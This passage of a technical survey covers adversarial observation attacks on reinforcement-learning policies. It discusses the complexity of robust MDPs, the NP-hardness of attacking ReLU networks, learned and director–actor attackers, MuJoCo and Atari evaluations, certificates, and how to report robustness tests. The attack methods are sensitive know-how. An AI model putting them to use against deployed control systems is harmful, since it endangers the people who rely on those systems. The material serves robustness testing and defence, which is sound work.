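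A variable's state is the same in every environment, so a policy that looks only at the current state has to treat the variable the same way for every clause. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, a policy that follows it pays nothing in any environment. If not, round the policy's probabilities to get an assignment. At least one clause is false under it, and whichever variable the victim picks in that clause, it makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half. Payments start at step 3, so the expected cost in that environment is at least

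$$\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 3.645 on a scale from 0 to 10. An algorithm that always found a policy within 3.6 of the best would therefore solve 3-SAT. Evaluating a given policy still requires solving only one linear system per clause.

Li's and Kitamura's constructions depend on the victim having no memory. If the victim remembered which clause state it had passed through, it could choose a value that suits that clause and always avoid the penalty. Grand-Clément shows the advantage of memory in the three-state model with a good and a bad state. Suppose the attacker decides once whether the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, or the reverse. The best policy without memory flips a coin each time, which is worth 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can flip a coin for the first action and use the result to choose the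 right action for the rest of the episode, which is worth 4.29. But Li points out that the space needed to store a policy that uses the whole past can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Rectangular sets

If the attacker can choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action, the best policy is also easy to find. Its worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

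For each action, the algorithm finds the worst row as it would for a fixed policy, then picks the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose the next state's expected value is 6.2 after one action, but the attacker can lower it to 5.2, while another action always leads to a state worth 5.5. If both actions have the same immediate reward, the second is the robust choice. Each round of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, as it does when computing an attack.

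If the set is rectangular only by state, the best policy may have to randomise. In the version of the three-state model where making one action worse makes the other better, always taking the same action guarantees 0.47, while choosing each action with probability 0.5 guarantees 2.37. Memory no longer helps, because the attacker can give both actions a 0.5 chance of reaching the good state, which leaves the victim nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves that closed, convex sets of this kind always have an optimal policy without memory.

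The defender's problem is still somewhat harder than the attacker's. Grand-Clément notes that the convex program for a fixed policy's worst-case value doesn't carry over directly to the best policy, whose equation combines a maximum with a minimum and may be neither convex nor concave in the values. Kitamura and colleagues show how to find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the running time is polynomial in the input's length when $\gamma$ is fixed.

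The attacker's false observations form a rectangular set, but this doesn't help the defender. When the defender changes its action for one observation, it changes what the attacker can do in every state where that observation can be falsely shown.

### What a trainer can do with an attack algorithm

An efficient attack algorithm lets a trainer compute the exact worst-case value of any candidate policy. The trainer can then compare candidates, reject fragile ones and guarantee a minimum value for the policy it chooses. But if every candidate it has tried does badly, the trainer can't tell whether a better one exists.

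No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without one. Sometimes this bound is enough to prove a policy optimal, as on the grid, where the defended policy reaches the bound of 3. In Kitamura's construction, however, the victim can avoid all costs in each environment taken alone, so the bound is zero cost whether or not the formula has a satisfying assignment.

A trainer could also use the attack algorithm to repeatedly find the worst environment for the current policy and adjust the policy slightly to do better there. Earlier papers, including one by Kitamura and other colleagues, had claimed that this method finds a near-optimal policy in polynomially many steps for very general sets of environments. Kitamura and colleagues disprove the claim with a counterexample that has three states and two environments. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505,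 while always taking the first has one of 0.1. But any small shift from the second action towards the first raises the cost in at least one environment. If training starts from the worse policy with a small enough step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

The loop does work for sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether it works for sets that are rectangular only by state. A trainer can instead use policy iteration, which computes the worst attack on the current policy and then picks the best action probabilities in every state against the resulting worst-case values. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is closed and convex, each round multiplies the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the best possible one by at most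 $\gamma$.

Even with a rectangular set, finding a robust policy becomes hard again if the policy must meet several requirements at once. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any memoryless policy can keep several costs below a limit in every allowed environment. Checking a given policy is still easy, because the trainer can compute the worst case for each cost separately.

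## Neural-network policies and very large state spaces

McMahan and colleagues conclude that "optimal attacks can always be computed or learned efficiently", while Sun and colleagues warn that learning the attack as an MDP "may become intractable in a large state space". Both are right. McMahan and colleagues count an attack as efficient if it takes time polynomial in the size of the full tables for the environment and the policy, but Sun and colleagues attack neural networks that take images as input, for which those tables would be too large to write out.

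With $k$ binary variables there are $2^k$ states, and there are about $10^{16{,}992}$ possible images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 grey levels. Most of these images never appear in any game, but counting only real game situations still leaves too many to enumerate. An Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, different contents. An attacker that learns by trial and error has the same problem if it treats every state separately, because it would have to visit each relevant state at least once.

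For some environments, an algorithm can work directly from the program that describes the environment, without writing out the tables. But no such algorithm can run in polynomial time on all environments.

### Planning from a compact description

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, study MDPs whose states are settings of true-or-false variables. For each action and each variable, a small decision tree gives the probability that the variable will be true after the action. In their example, an agent is at the beach, and the two variables are "moat" and "castle". Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. With 50 variables, an action needs 50 such trees, while a full table of its transition probabilities would have $2^{100}$ entries.

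The planner has to decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The table below shows how hard this is. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those solvable with exponential memory.

| What the planner sees | Number of steps | Explicit tables | Compact description |
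|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Polynomial | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| True state | Unlimited | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| Partial signals | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Partial signals | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the planner sees the true state and the number of steps is polynomial, an algorithm can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. This needs little memory because the algorithm stores only the current branch, but there are exponentially many branches to explore. If the planner has unlimited steps, an algorithm can write out the tables and solve them in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every compactly described problem of this kind in polynomial time, even if P equals NP, because EXP provably contains problems outside P. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*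 (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies many more variants with a limited number of steps, some of which are also provably intractable.

The same hardness applies to attacks on a fixed policy. As with POMDPs, adding one false observation for each action, which triggers that action, lets the attacker choose everything the victim does. Finding the best attack then means solving the planning problem with the signs of the rewards reversed. Naming the actions takes only a few extra bits, so the description stays compact. The victim's policy in this construction is trivial, and the difficulty comes entirely from the environment.

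Discounting can make the problem easier. Littman and colleagues note that maximising discounted reward is essentially equivalent to reaching a goal, but that for compact models the equivalence may need a discount factor $\gamma$ exponentially close to 1, such as $1-2^{-k}$. If $\gamma$ is instead fixed, an attacker who accepts a small error can ignore distant rewards, as in the POMDP case, and so needs only polynomial memory. The search can still take far too long. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the attacker has to look 917 steps ahead. Even with two options per step and no randomness, there are $2^{917}$, or about $10^{276}$, possible plans.

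Very long episodes can make the problem hard even with explicit tables. Kiefer, Novotný and colleagues prove that computing an optimal policy for exactly $n$ steps is EXP-complete when $n$ is written in binary, which takes only 20 digits for a million. The best action can depend on exactly how many steps remain. Endless discounted problems avoid this difficulty because the best action depends only on the state.

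An attacker could also consider only attack rules that are short enough to store, such as neural networks of a certain size. For compact, fully observed models, Littman and colleagues show that limiting plans to polynomial size lowers the complexity from EXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, or to $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete if the plan can't contain loops. For explicit tables, however, requiring the plan to be a fixed sequence of actions raises the complexity from P-complete to NP-complete. Tabular MDPs are easy because the planner can choose an action separately for each state, which a fixed sequence doesn't allow.

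Restricting the size of the attack rule may also exclude every optimal attack. Liberatore (2004) proves that some compactly described MDPs have no optimal policy with a polynomial-length description, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### When one step is already hard

Attacking a neural network can be hard even if the environment is tiny. Suppose the environment has a single state and the episode ends after one action. The attacker only has to find an input, within a small box around the true observation, that makes the network choose a bad action. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for networks made of *ReLU units*. Each unit computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0,z)$.

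Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a proof of this in *Reluplex* (2017), but Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that both halves of the proof contain errors. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the successful input as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but they didn't show that it can always be written with few enough digits. To show that the problem is NP-hard, they added units meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but those units also allowed every number in between.

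Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves of the proof. To show membership in NP, they use a list of the active units, those with $z \ge 0$, as the certificate. Once this list is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so a linear program can check whether a suitable input exists.

For hardness, they turn a 3-SAT formula into a network with a single hidden layer. If the formula has $n$ variables, the network takes $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

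$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|x_i-\tfrac12\Big|-\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\ 1-L_j(x)\big).$$

$L_j$ is the sum of the three terms of clause $j$, where a plain variable contributes $x_i$ and a negated one contributes $1-x_i$. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, and one more can compute each clause.

The first sum is at most $n/2$, and reaches $n/2$ only if every $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. At such a point, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause and nothing for the others. So $N$ can reach $n/2$ exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. For the formula

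$$(x_1\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3\lor x_4),$$

the input $(1,0,0,0)$ makes the second clause false and gives $N=2-1=1$. The input $(1,0,1,0)$ makes both clauses true and gives the maximum of 2.

To turn this into an attack, let $N(x)$ be the network's score for "accelerate", give "brake" a constant score of $n/2-1/2$, and let the victim take the action with the higher score. If the formula is satisfiable, the attacker can raise the score for "accelerate" to $n/2$. Otherwise, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves at least one clause false. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of $D$, the first sum was at most $n/2-D$ before rounding and the clause subtracted at least $1-D$, so the score was at most $n/2-1$. The attacker can therefore make the victim accelerate exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the highest possible scores in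 the two cases differ by at least 1, even estimating that score to within 0.4 is NP-hard.

The problem remains hard even if the attacker can make only tiny changes. If each input can move only 0.001 away from 0.5, a network can restore the full range from 0 to 1 by multiplying these changes by 500. Sälzer and Lange prove that the general problem, which also allows several conditions on the outputs, is NP-hard even if the network's weights and constants take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

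### Solving the one-step problem exactly

If the number of ReLU units is fixed, the one-step problem takes polynomial time, since an algorithm can solve one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive units. But $r$ units have up to $2^r$ patterns. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 ReLU units each. The solver split on far fewer than 300 units in every test.

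The solver's running time depended heavily on the size of the box. At one of five test points, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per input could alter the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. At another point, it took 24 seconds to find a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, but about ten minutes to prove that no change of up to 0.025 could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying the convolutional networks often used on images, also relies on many units never needing to be split.

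An exact solver can also help find the optimal attack over a whole episode if the environment has few enough true states to list. For a deterministic victim, the tester uses the solver to check, for each state and action, whether some allowed observation triggers that action. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, this takes at most 4,000 queries. The results give the attacker's options in every state, and value iteration then finds the optimal attack. If the solver runs out of time on some queries, the tester can still bound the worst-case value. Assuming the attacker can trigger all the undecided actions gives a lower bound, and assuming it can trigger none of them gives an upper bound.

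### Training a network as the attacker

For large environments, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, replace the exact calculation with a second neural network that learns to attack the first. At each step:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$.
2. The program replaces $s+\Delta$ with the nearest point in $B(s)$. If the allowed set is a box, this means cutting any change that is too large down to the limit.
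3. The victim receives the result and acts.
4. The attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward.

A standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the attacker's network to collect more reward over the whole episode. Unlike the heuristic attacks, this attack can learn to delay a lie, as the optimal attacker does in the four-state example. The attacker only has to run the victim and observe the rewards, so it doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. In two simulated-robot tests, an earlier attack made the robots stop, while the learned attack made them move backwards.

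Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe this attack. The optimal attack solves the MDP they train on, but a neural network may be unable to represent it, and training may never find it.

Learning an attack is much harder when the policy's input is an image. Against an Atari policy, the attacker's network has to choose a change for every pixel at every step. Sun and colleagues found that this network failed to learn a good attack within the number of training steps their own method needed. Russo and Proutiere instead reduced the images to a few features before training the attacker. Sun and colleagues object that choosing those features takes expert knowledge that is often hard to obtain.

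### The director and the actor

Sun and colleagues divide the attack into two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the victim's behaviour should change. An *actor*, an optimisation routine that does no learning, searches for a false observation that causes this change.

If the victim is deterministic, the director names a target action $\hat a$. The actor then solves

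$$\max_{\bar s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\bar s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\bar s)\Big],$$

where $\pi(a\mid\bar s)$ is the probability the network gives to each action before the victim picks the highest. If the maximum is positive, the victim takes the target action. Otherwise it takes some other action, and the director learns from whatever happens.

If the victim randomises, the director chooses a direction in which to move the action probabilities, written as one number per action, with the numbers adding up to zero. The actor looks for the allowed observation that moves the probabilities furthest in exactly this direction. Suppose the victim's probabilities are $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and the director chooses $(-1,0,1)$. If one false image produces $(0.45,0.3,0.25)$ and another produces $(0.3,0.3,0.4)$, the actor picks the second.

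Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the director, combined with this actor, is an optimal observation attack. The actor can always go as far as possible because, once the worst-case values of the next states are fixed, the victim's expected return is an average over actions, weighted by its action probabilities. The return therefore changes at a constant rate as those probabilities move in any one direction, so if a small move harms the victim, a larger one in the same direction harms it more.

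In some states, such as $s_1$ in the four-state example, every lie would help the victim, so the attacker should tell the truth. The proof relies on a set of "outermost" policies whose printed definition leaves this case out. The theorem still holds because the director can choose a direction in which no allowed observation can move the probabilities, and the actor then leaves them unchanged.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the attacker knows the victim's fixed policy. It also requires the director and the actor to solve their problems exactly, however long that takes. Sun and colleagues call this an *optimal formulation*, meaning that every exact solution of the attacker's problem is an optimal attack. In practice, the director and the actor find only approximate solutions.

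For a deterministic victim, the actor has to solve the one-step problem that is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Sun and colleagues describe this problem as simple and directly solvable, but their actor takes only a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which can miss an attack that exists. For example, if every input to the network built from a 3-SAT formula starts at 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so no clause subtracts anything. Standard software also treats the slope of a ReLU unit at $z=0$ as 0, so the computed gradient is zero. The actor therefore leaves the observation unchanged, even if another allowed input would make the victim accelerate. Sun and colleagues suggest taking several gradient steps for a stronger actor, but that doesn't help from this starting point because the gradient is zero at every step.

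For a victim that randomises, there is a further approximation. Few observations move the probabilities in exactly the requested direction, so Sun and colleagues let the actor maximise

$$\text{distance moved}+\lambda\times\text{cosine of the angle to the requested direction},$$

with $\lambda=1$ in their main experiments. This can favour a large move in the wrong direction. An observation that moves the probabilities by 0.1 in exactly the right direction scores 1.1, while one that moves them by 0.5 at an angle of 45 degrees scores about 1.2.

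The director's training is also approximate, and Sun and colleagues expect this to matter more in large environments than the change to the actor's objective. Their method greatly reduces the number of choices in each state, but the director must still plan over all the game's states, and deep reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. In three small environments, they confirmed that the method can find the optimal attack despite the approximate objective. On the Atari games, they could compare it only with other approximate attacks.

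## What the results mean for testing a policy

Every attack a tester tries gives an upper bound on the worst-case value, but no number of failed attacks gives a lower bound. A lower bound requires an argument that covers all allowed attacks. This can be a proof that a known attack is close to optimal, or a *certificate*, which is a calculation that guarantees the victim a minimum reward without finding the optimal attack.

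Failed attacks can make a policy look more robust than it is. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a robustly trained policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Three of the five older attacks they tried raised its average score, from 4,292 to between 4,662 and 4,986. An attacker can always leave the observations unchanged, so the worst-case score can't be higher than the score without an attack. The higher scores therefore showed only that those attacks were poor. Their own learned attack cut the score to 2,511, and a year later Sun and colleagues cut it to −1,296.

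Even the upper bound is uncertain when it comes from a limited number of episodes. Under the learned attack, a policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, averaged 1,076 over 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 791, so the average has a standard error of about 112. Picking the lowest of many such averages also tends to underestimate the policy's return under the chosen attack. Among 2,000 equally strong attackers, the lowest average would typically be more than three standard errors too low. A tester can remove this bias by rerunning the chosen attack on fresh episodes.

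### Checking an attack in a known model

If the model is an explicit table, a tester can check whether an attack is close to optimal without trusting the program that found it. Let $v(s)$ be the victim's value under the attack, which the tester computes by solving one linear system. Then put $v$ in place of $W$ in the right-hand side of the worst-case Bellman equation for false observations. The result, $(Tv)(s)$, is the lowest value the attacker could reach by changing its choice for one step and then going back to the original attack. If that change never lowers the value by more than $\delta$ in any state, then

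$$v(s)-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ W(s)\ \le\ v(s).$$

The upper bound holds because an actual attack achieves $v$. For the lower bound, suppose the attacker switches to some other attack for one step, then two, then three, and so on. Each extra step lowers the victim's value by at most $\delta$, discounted by when the step occurs, so the total reduction is at most $\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the attack is within 1 of optimal, where values can range from 0 to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

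The check takes about as much computation as one round of value iteration. It also works for a vector $v$ that is not the value of any attack, such as the output of value iteration. In that case, if $v$ and $Tv$ differ by at most $\delta$, $v$ is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the worst-case value, but may be too high or too low.

The check has to cover every state that an allowed attack could reach. In the four-state example of an observation attack, suppose the attacker lies in $s_1$ and tells the truth in $s_2$, which gives the victim a value of 9 in both states. Telling the truth in $s_1$ would raise the victim's value to 9.1, so the attacker can't improve by switching there. Lying in $s_2$ would lower it to −9, so $\delta=18$ and the attack is far from optimal. But the lie in $s_1$ sends the victim straight to $g$, so a tester who runs this attack from $s_1$ never sees $s_2$. On the states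 visited, $\delta=0$ and the attack looks optimal, although the true worst case from $s_1$ is −7.1. A small Bellman error on sampled episodes therefore doesn't prove that an attack on a neural-network policy is close to optimal.

### When the model is only an estimate

If a tester estimates the transition probabilities from data, the same check gives the worst case for the estimated model, which may differ from the worst case in the real environment. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and each estimated row of the transition table is within a total variation distance $\beta$ of the true row. The value of any attack can then be wrong by up to

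$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and so can the worst-case value. With $\beta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 9.9, and solving the attack MDP more precisely does nothing to reduce it. More data would help, but for a row with two equally likely next states, a tester needs almost a million observations to be 95% sure of an error below 0.001.

A tester can instead give each transition probability a range and let the attacker choose within it. For observation attacks, the worst-case Bellman equation becomes

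$$W(s)=\min_{\bar s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,W(s')\Big].$$

The ranges are rectangular, so this still takes polynomial time. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the solution is a lower bound on the real worst-case value. To get an upper bound, the tester can run the attack in the real environment, or evaluate it with the probabilities in each range most favourable to the victim.

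The ranges have to be right for every row at once. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 rows, so if each range has a 95% chance of being right, about 500 will be wrong. The tester therefore needs wider ranges or more data than would be enough for a single row.

### Learned attacks from 2019 to 2022

For most neural-network policies, testers can't check an attack this way, so they compare it with other attacks. Russo and Proutiere compared learned attacks with a gradient attack on four simple control tasks. The attacks could change each observation by at most 0.05 in Euclidean distance. The table gives the average loss of reward for the policies the attacks were trained on.

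| Task | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cartpole | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | none (gain of 0.4%) | 17.9% |

They had found this gradient attack to be the most effective of its kind, but a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the LunarLander policy was safe at this perturbation size.

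The damage an attack does also depends on how the attacker searches. In a separate test on MountainCar, where the car loses 1 point per step until it gets up a hill, the victim averaged −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under the gradient attack and −163.2 under the learned attack. When the learned attack also used the victim's gradients to guide its exploration, the average fell to −173.6. The attack problem and the perturbation limit were the same, so −163.2 was not the worst case.

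Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Sun and colleagues, used larger tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which simulated robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. The attacker could change every number in the observation by a small amount at every step. The "standard" policies in the table were trained with PPO, a common training algorithm, and the "robust" ones with PPO plus the smoothness penalty introduced in 2020. The director–actor attack comes from Sun and colleagues.

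| Task and largest change | Policy | No attack | Best of five older attacks | Learned attack (2021) | Director–actor attack (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | standard | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | robust | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | standard | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | robust | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | standard | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
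| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | robust | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant, 0.15 | standard | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, 0.15 | robust | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

The learned attack did more damage than any of the five older attacks in all eight cases, and the director–actor attack did still more in seven of them. Sun and colleagues also attacked four policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained alongside a learned attacker. The Ant policy scored 3,765 under the strongest earlier attack but only 220 under the new one. Earlier evaluations had overstated the worst-case scores of all eight robustly trained policies from earlier work that Sun and colleagues tested.

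On Atari games, the learned attack of 2021 was much weaker. With pixel changes of at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, it lowered a Pong policy's score only from 21 to 20, barely more than random noise did. A simple gradient attack lowered the score to −10, and the director–actor attack lowered it to −21, the minimum. An attack that would be optimal if trained perfectly can therefore give a looser upper bound on the policy's worst-case score than a simple gradient attack does.

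### The same defences in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations trained new policies with the same defences and attacked them again. In December 2025, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* trained 17 policies per method and reported the median policy's results under six attacks. In September 2026, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou) tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers. Earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The table shows average scores on HalfCheetah with the same limit of 0.15, without an attack and under the strongest one. RADIAL trains the policy on an upper bound for its loss under attack, and WocaR trains a second network to estimate the worst-case value.

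| Defence | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,054 → 4,028 |
| WocaR | 4,723 → 2,270 | 5,666 → −89 |

WocaR was the most robust of the three defences in the first evaluation and the least robust in the second. The two evaluations tested different policies. Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator and tested WocaR without the extra smoothness penalty that earlier work had added. Stronger attacks can't explain the change in ranking, since the other two defences did better under the larger set of attackers. A robustness score therefore applies only to the policy tested, and a tester can't assume that another policy trained with the same method will match it.

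The results for the smoothness penalty on Walker2d are more consistent. The strongest attack cut the score by about a third in 2021 and by more than three quarters in 2022. The drop was from 4,875 to 997 in December 2025 and from 6,129 to 401 in September 2026.

No single attack was reliably the strongest. The director–actor attack did the most damage to 10 of the 20 policies in the December 2025 evaluation, but it was the strongest in only one of the 18 combinations of defence and task that Andam and colleagues tested. Robust SARSA, an older heuristic, was the strongest in 10 of those 18. It trains a network to estimate the value of the victim's actions, then searches for false observations that make the victim choose low-value actions. On Walker2d, a policy trained alongside a director–actor attacker scored 4,701 under the learned attack and 3,737 under the director–actor attack, but only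 1,624 under Robust SARSA.

The best settings for an attack also depend on the victim. Andam and colleagues trained director–actor attackers with 432 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, against each of six defences. They compared the strongest 5% for each defence and found little overlap. A tester who tunes an attack on one policy and reuses its settings on another may therefore get a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the policy is robust.

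A thorough search takes a lot of computing time. Evaluating all six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, not counting the extra evaluations used to choose the training settings. Trying fewer settings would take less time, but when Andam and colleagues sampled up to 56 random settings for Robust SARSA, they never found a stronger attack than the full search had.

The newest defences have the best scores so far. Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, kept 4,111 of 4,781 on HalfCheetah and 2,155 of 4,627 on Walker2d. These scores are still only upper bounds on the worst-case score. For every defence, including their own, Andam and colleagues also chose the training settings that scored best against the attackers used for the final results, which favours policies that happen to resist those attackers. A test with new attackers would avoid this bias.

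### Certificates

Most current certificates for reward work by adding random noise to the policy's observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews and extends these methods. Before each decision, the victim adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation. An attacker who shifts the observation by much less than $\sigma$ hardly changes the distribution of the policy's inputs, so the policy's behaviour can't change much either, however irregular its neural network is.

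CROP, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this idea in two ways. One is to find how far an attacker can move a single observation without changing the chosen action. CROP averages the policy's estimated value for each action over the noise and rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has an average of $q_1$ and the next best has $q_2$, the action can't change as long as the observation moves by less than

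$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, this distance is 0.029. Where the attacker can move the observation further than that, CROP follows every action the attacker might be able to trigger and takes the lowest total reward. The number of action sequences to follow can grow exponentially.

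The other way is to bound the reward of the whole episode directly. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the attacker has one budget for the combined size of all its changes, it gains nothing by spreading them over the episode and adapting them to what happens. The worst case is the same as for one large shift at the first step. Suppose the noisy policy scores at least $C$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, and the changes $\delta_t$ satisfy $\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le\tau$. Under any such attack, it still scores at least $C$ with probability at least

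$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tau/\sigma\big).$$

For $p=0.9$ and $\tau=\sigma/2$, this probability is 0.78. Combining these probabilities for all thresholds $C$ gives a lower bound on the expected score, as *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) explains. The tester only needs to run the noisy policy many times without an attack.

Certificates of this kind cover only the noisy policy, so the victim has to keep adding the noise after the test. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given policy score, but it also makes it harder for the policy to act well.

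The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the tester estimates $p$ from a sample. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. If scores range over 100 points and the tester averages 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1.6 points at 99% confidence.

The paper's method, which builds on a 2024 framework called ReCePS, replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to optimise over. It then finds the lowest reward in that larger set, which can't be higher than the true worst-case reward. The paper applies this method to a *risk-averse* measure of reward, which gives policies with unpredictable results a lower score. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially against larger perturbations, but too much caution lowered the bounds again.

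To make the calculation tractable, they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Their formulas measure the total budget in two ways, by the sum of absolute changes and by the square root of the sum of squares, and the theorem by Kumar and colleagues justifies the assumption for both. But their general formulation also allows measures for which the assumption can fail. For example, if the limit applies to the sum of fourth powers, the attacker can make a change of size $\epsilon/2$ at each of 16 steps instead of one change of size $\epsilon$. The square root of the sum of squares is then $2\epsilon$. A certificate that considered only the first step could set the guaranteed reward higher than what the victim would actually get.

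For the perturbations used in the MuJoCo tests, the gap between noise-based certificates and the best known attack is enormous. On HalfCheetah, the attacker can change each of 17 numbers by 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps. A certificate for a total budget covers all of these attacks only if

$$\tau\ \ge\ 0.15\sqrt{17\times1000}\ \approx\ 19.6.$$

Suppose the noise has $\sigma=1$, as large as the normal variation in a standardised observation, and the noisy policy reaches some score in 99% of episodes without an attack. Under attack, the formula guarantees that score only with a probability below $10^{-60}$, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing beyond the lowest possible score. By comparison, the policy with the smoothness penalty still scored 3,796 against the strongest of 2,328 attackers. Adding the noise would change that score, but the certificate would still give almost no information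 about the true worst case. The smoothness bound based on total variation is also a certificate, but it is rarely informative when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### What a robustness report must state

A robustness report has to define the allowed set exactly, including whether a limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. The HalfCheetah calculation shows how much this matters.

A test should also give results for several sizes of perturbation. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attack of fixed strength can be too weak in one part of a task and too destructive in another. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and the attacker can hide its position completely, no policy can cross reliably, so the tester learns little about the policy from a low score. They are writing about training, but the same problem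 affects tests. Testing several sizes can also reveal that the search for attacks was weak. Raising the limit still allows every smaller perturbation, so the true worst-case value can't go up. If the measured score goes up by more than sampling error, the tester has missed a better attack.

The attacker's knowledge matters because each bound carries over in only one direction. An attack that works without access to the victim's network also works for an attacker who has access, so its upper bound applies to both. A lower bound for an attacker who sees the true state also applies to one who doesn't.

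Testers also have to report what the attacker minimises and how they summarise the results. Andam and colleagues report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of episodes. If an attack causes a disaster in one episode out of five, this measure may barely change even though the expected reward falls sharply. They also report the average score under the strongest few percent of attackers. Unlike the minimum, this average can rise when a tester adds useless attackers. The ranking of defences can also depend on the percentage chosen. On Walker2d, Advis beat the smoothness penalty when the average covered at most the strongest 2% of attackers, but lost when it covered more.

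A report should describe its search effort by listing the attacks, the settings tried, the training steps and the number of random seeds. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) publishes every value it tried: 144 combinations of settings for Robust SARSA, 200 for the learned attack and 432 for the director–actor attack, with three seeds. It trained the learned and director–actor attacks for 2 million steps each. Another tester can repeat or extend this search.

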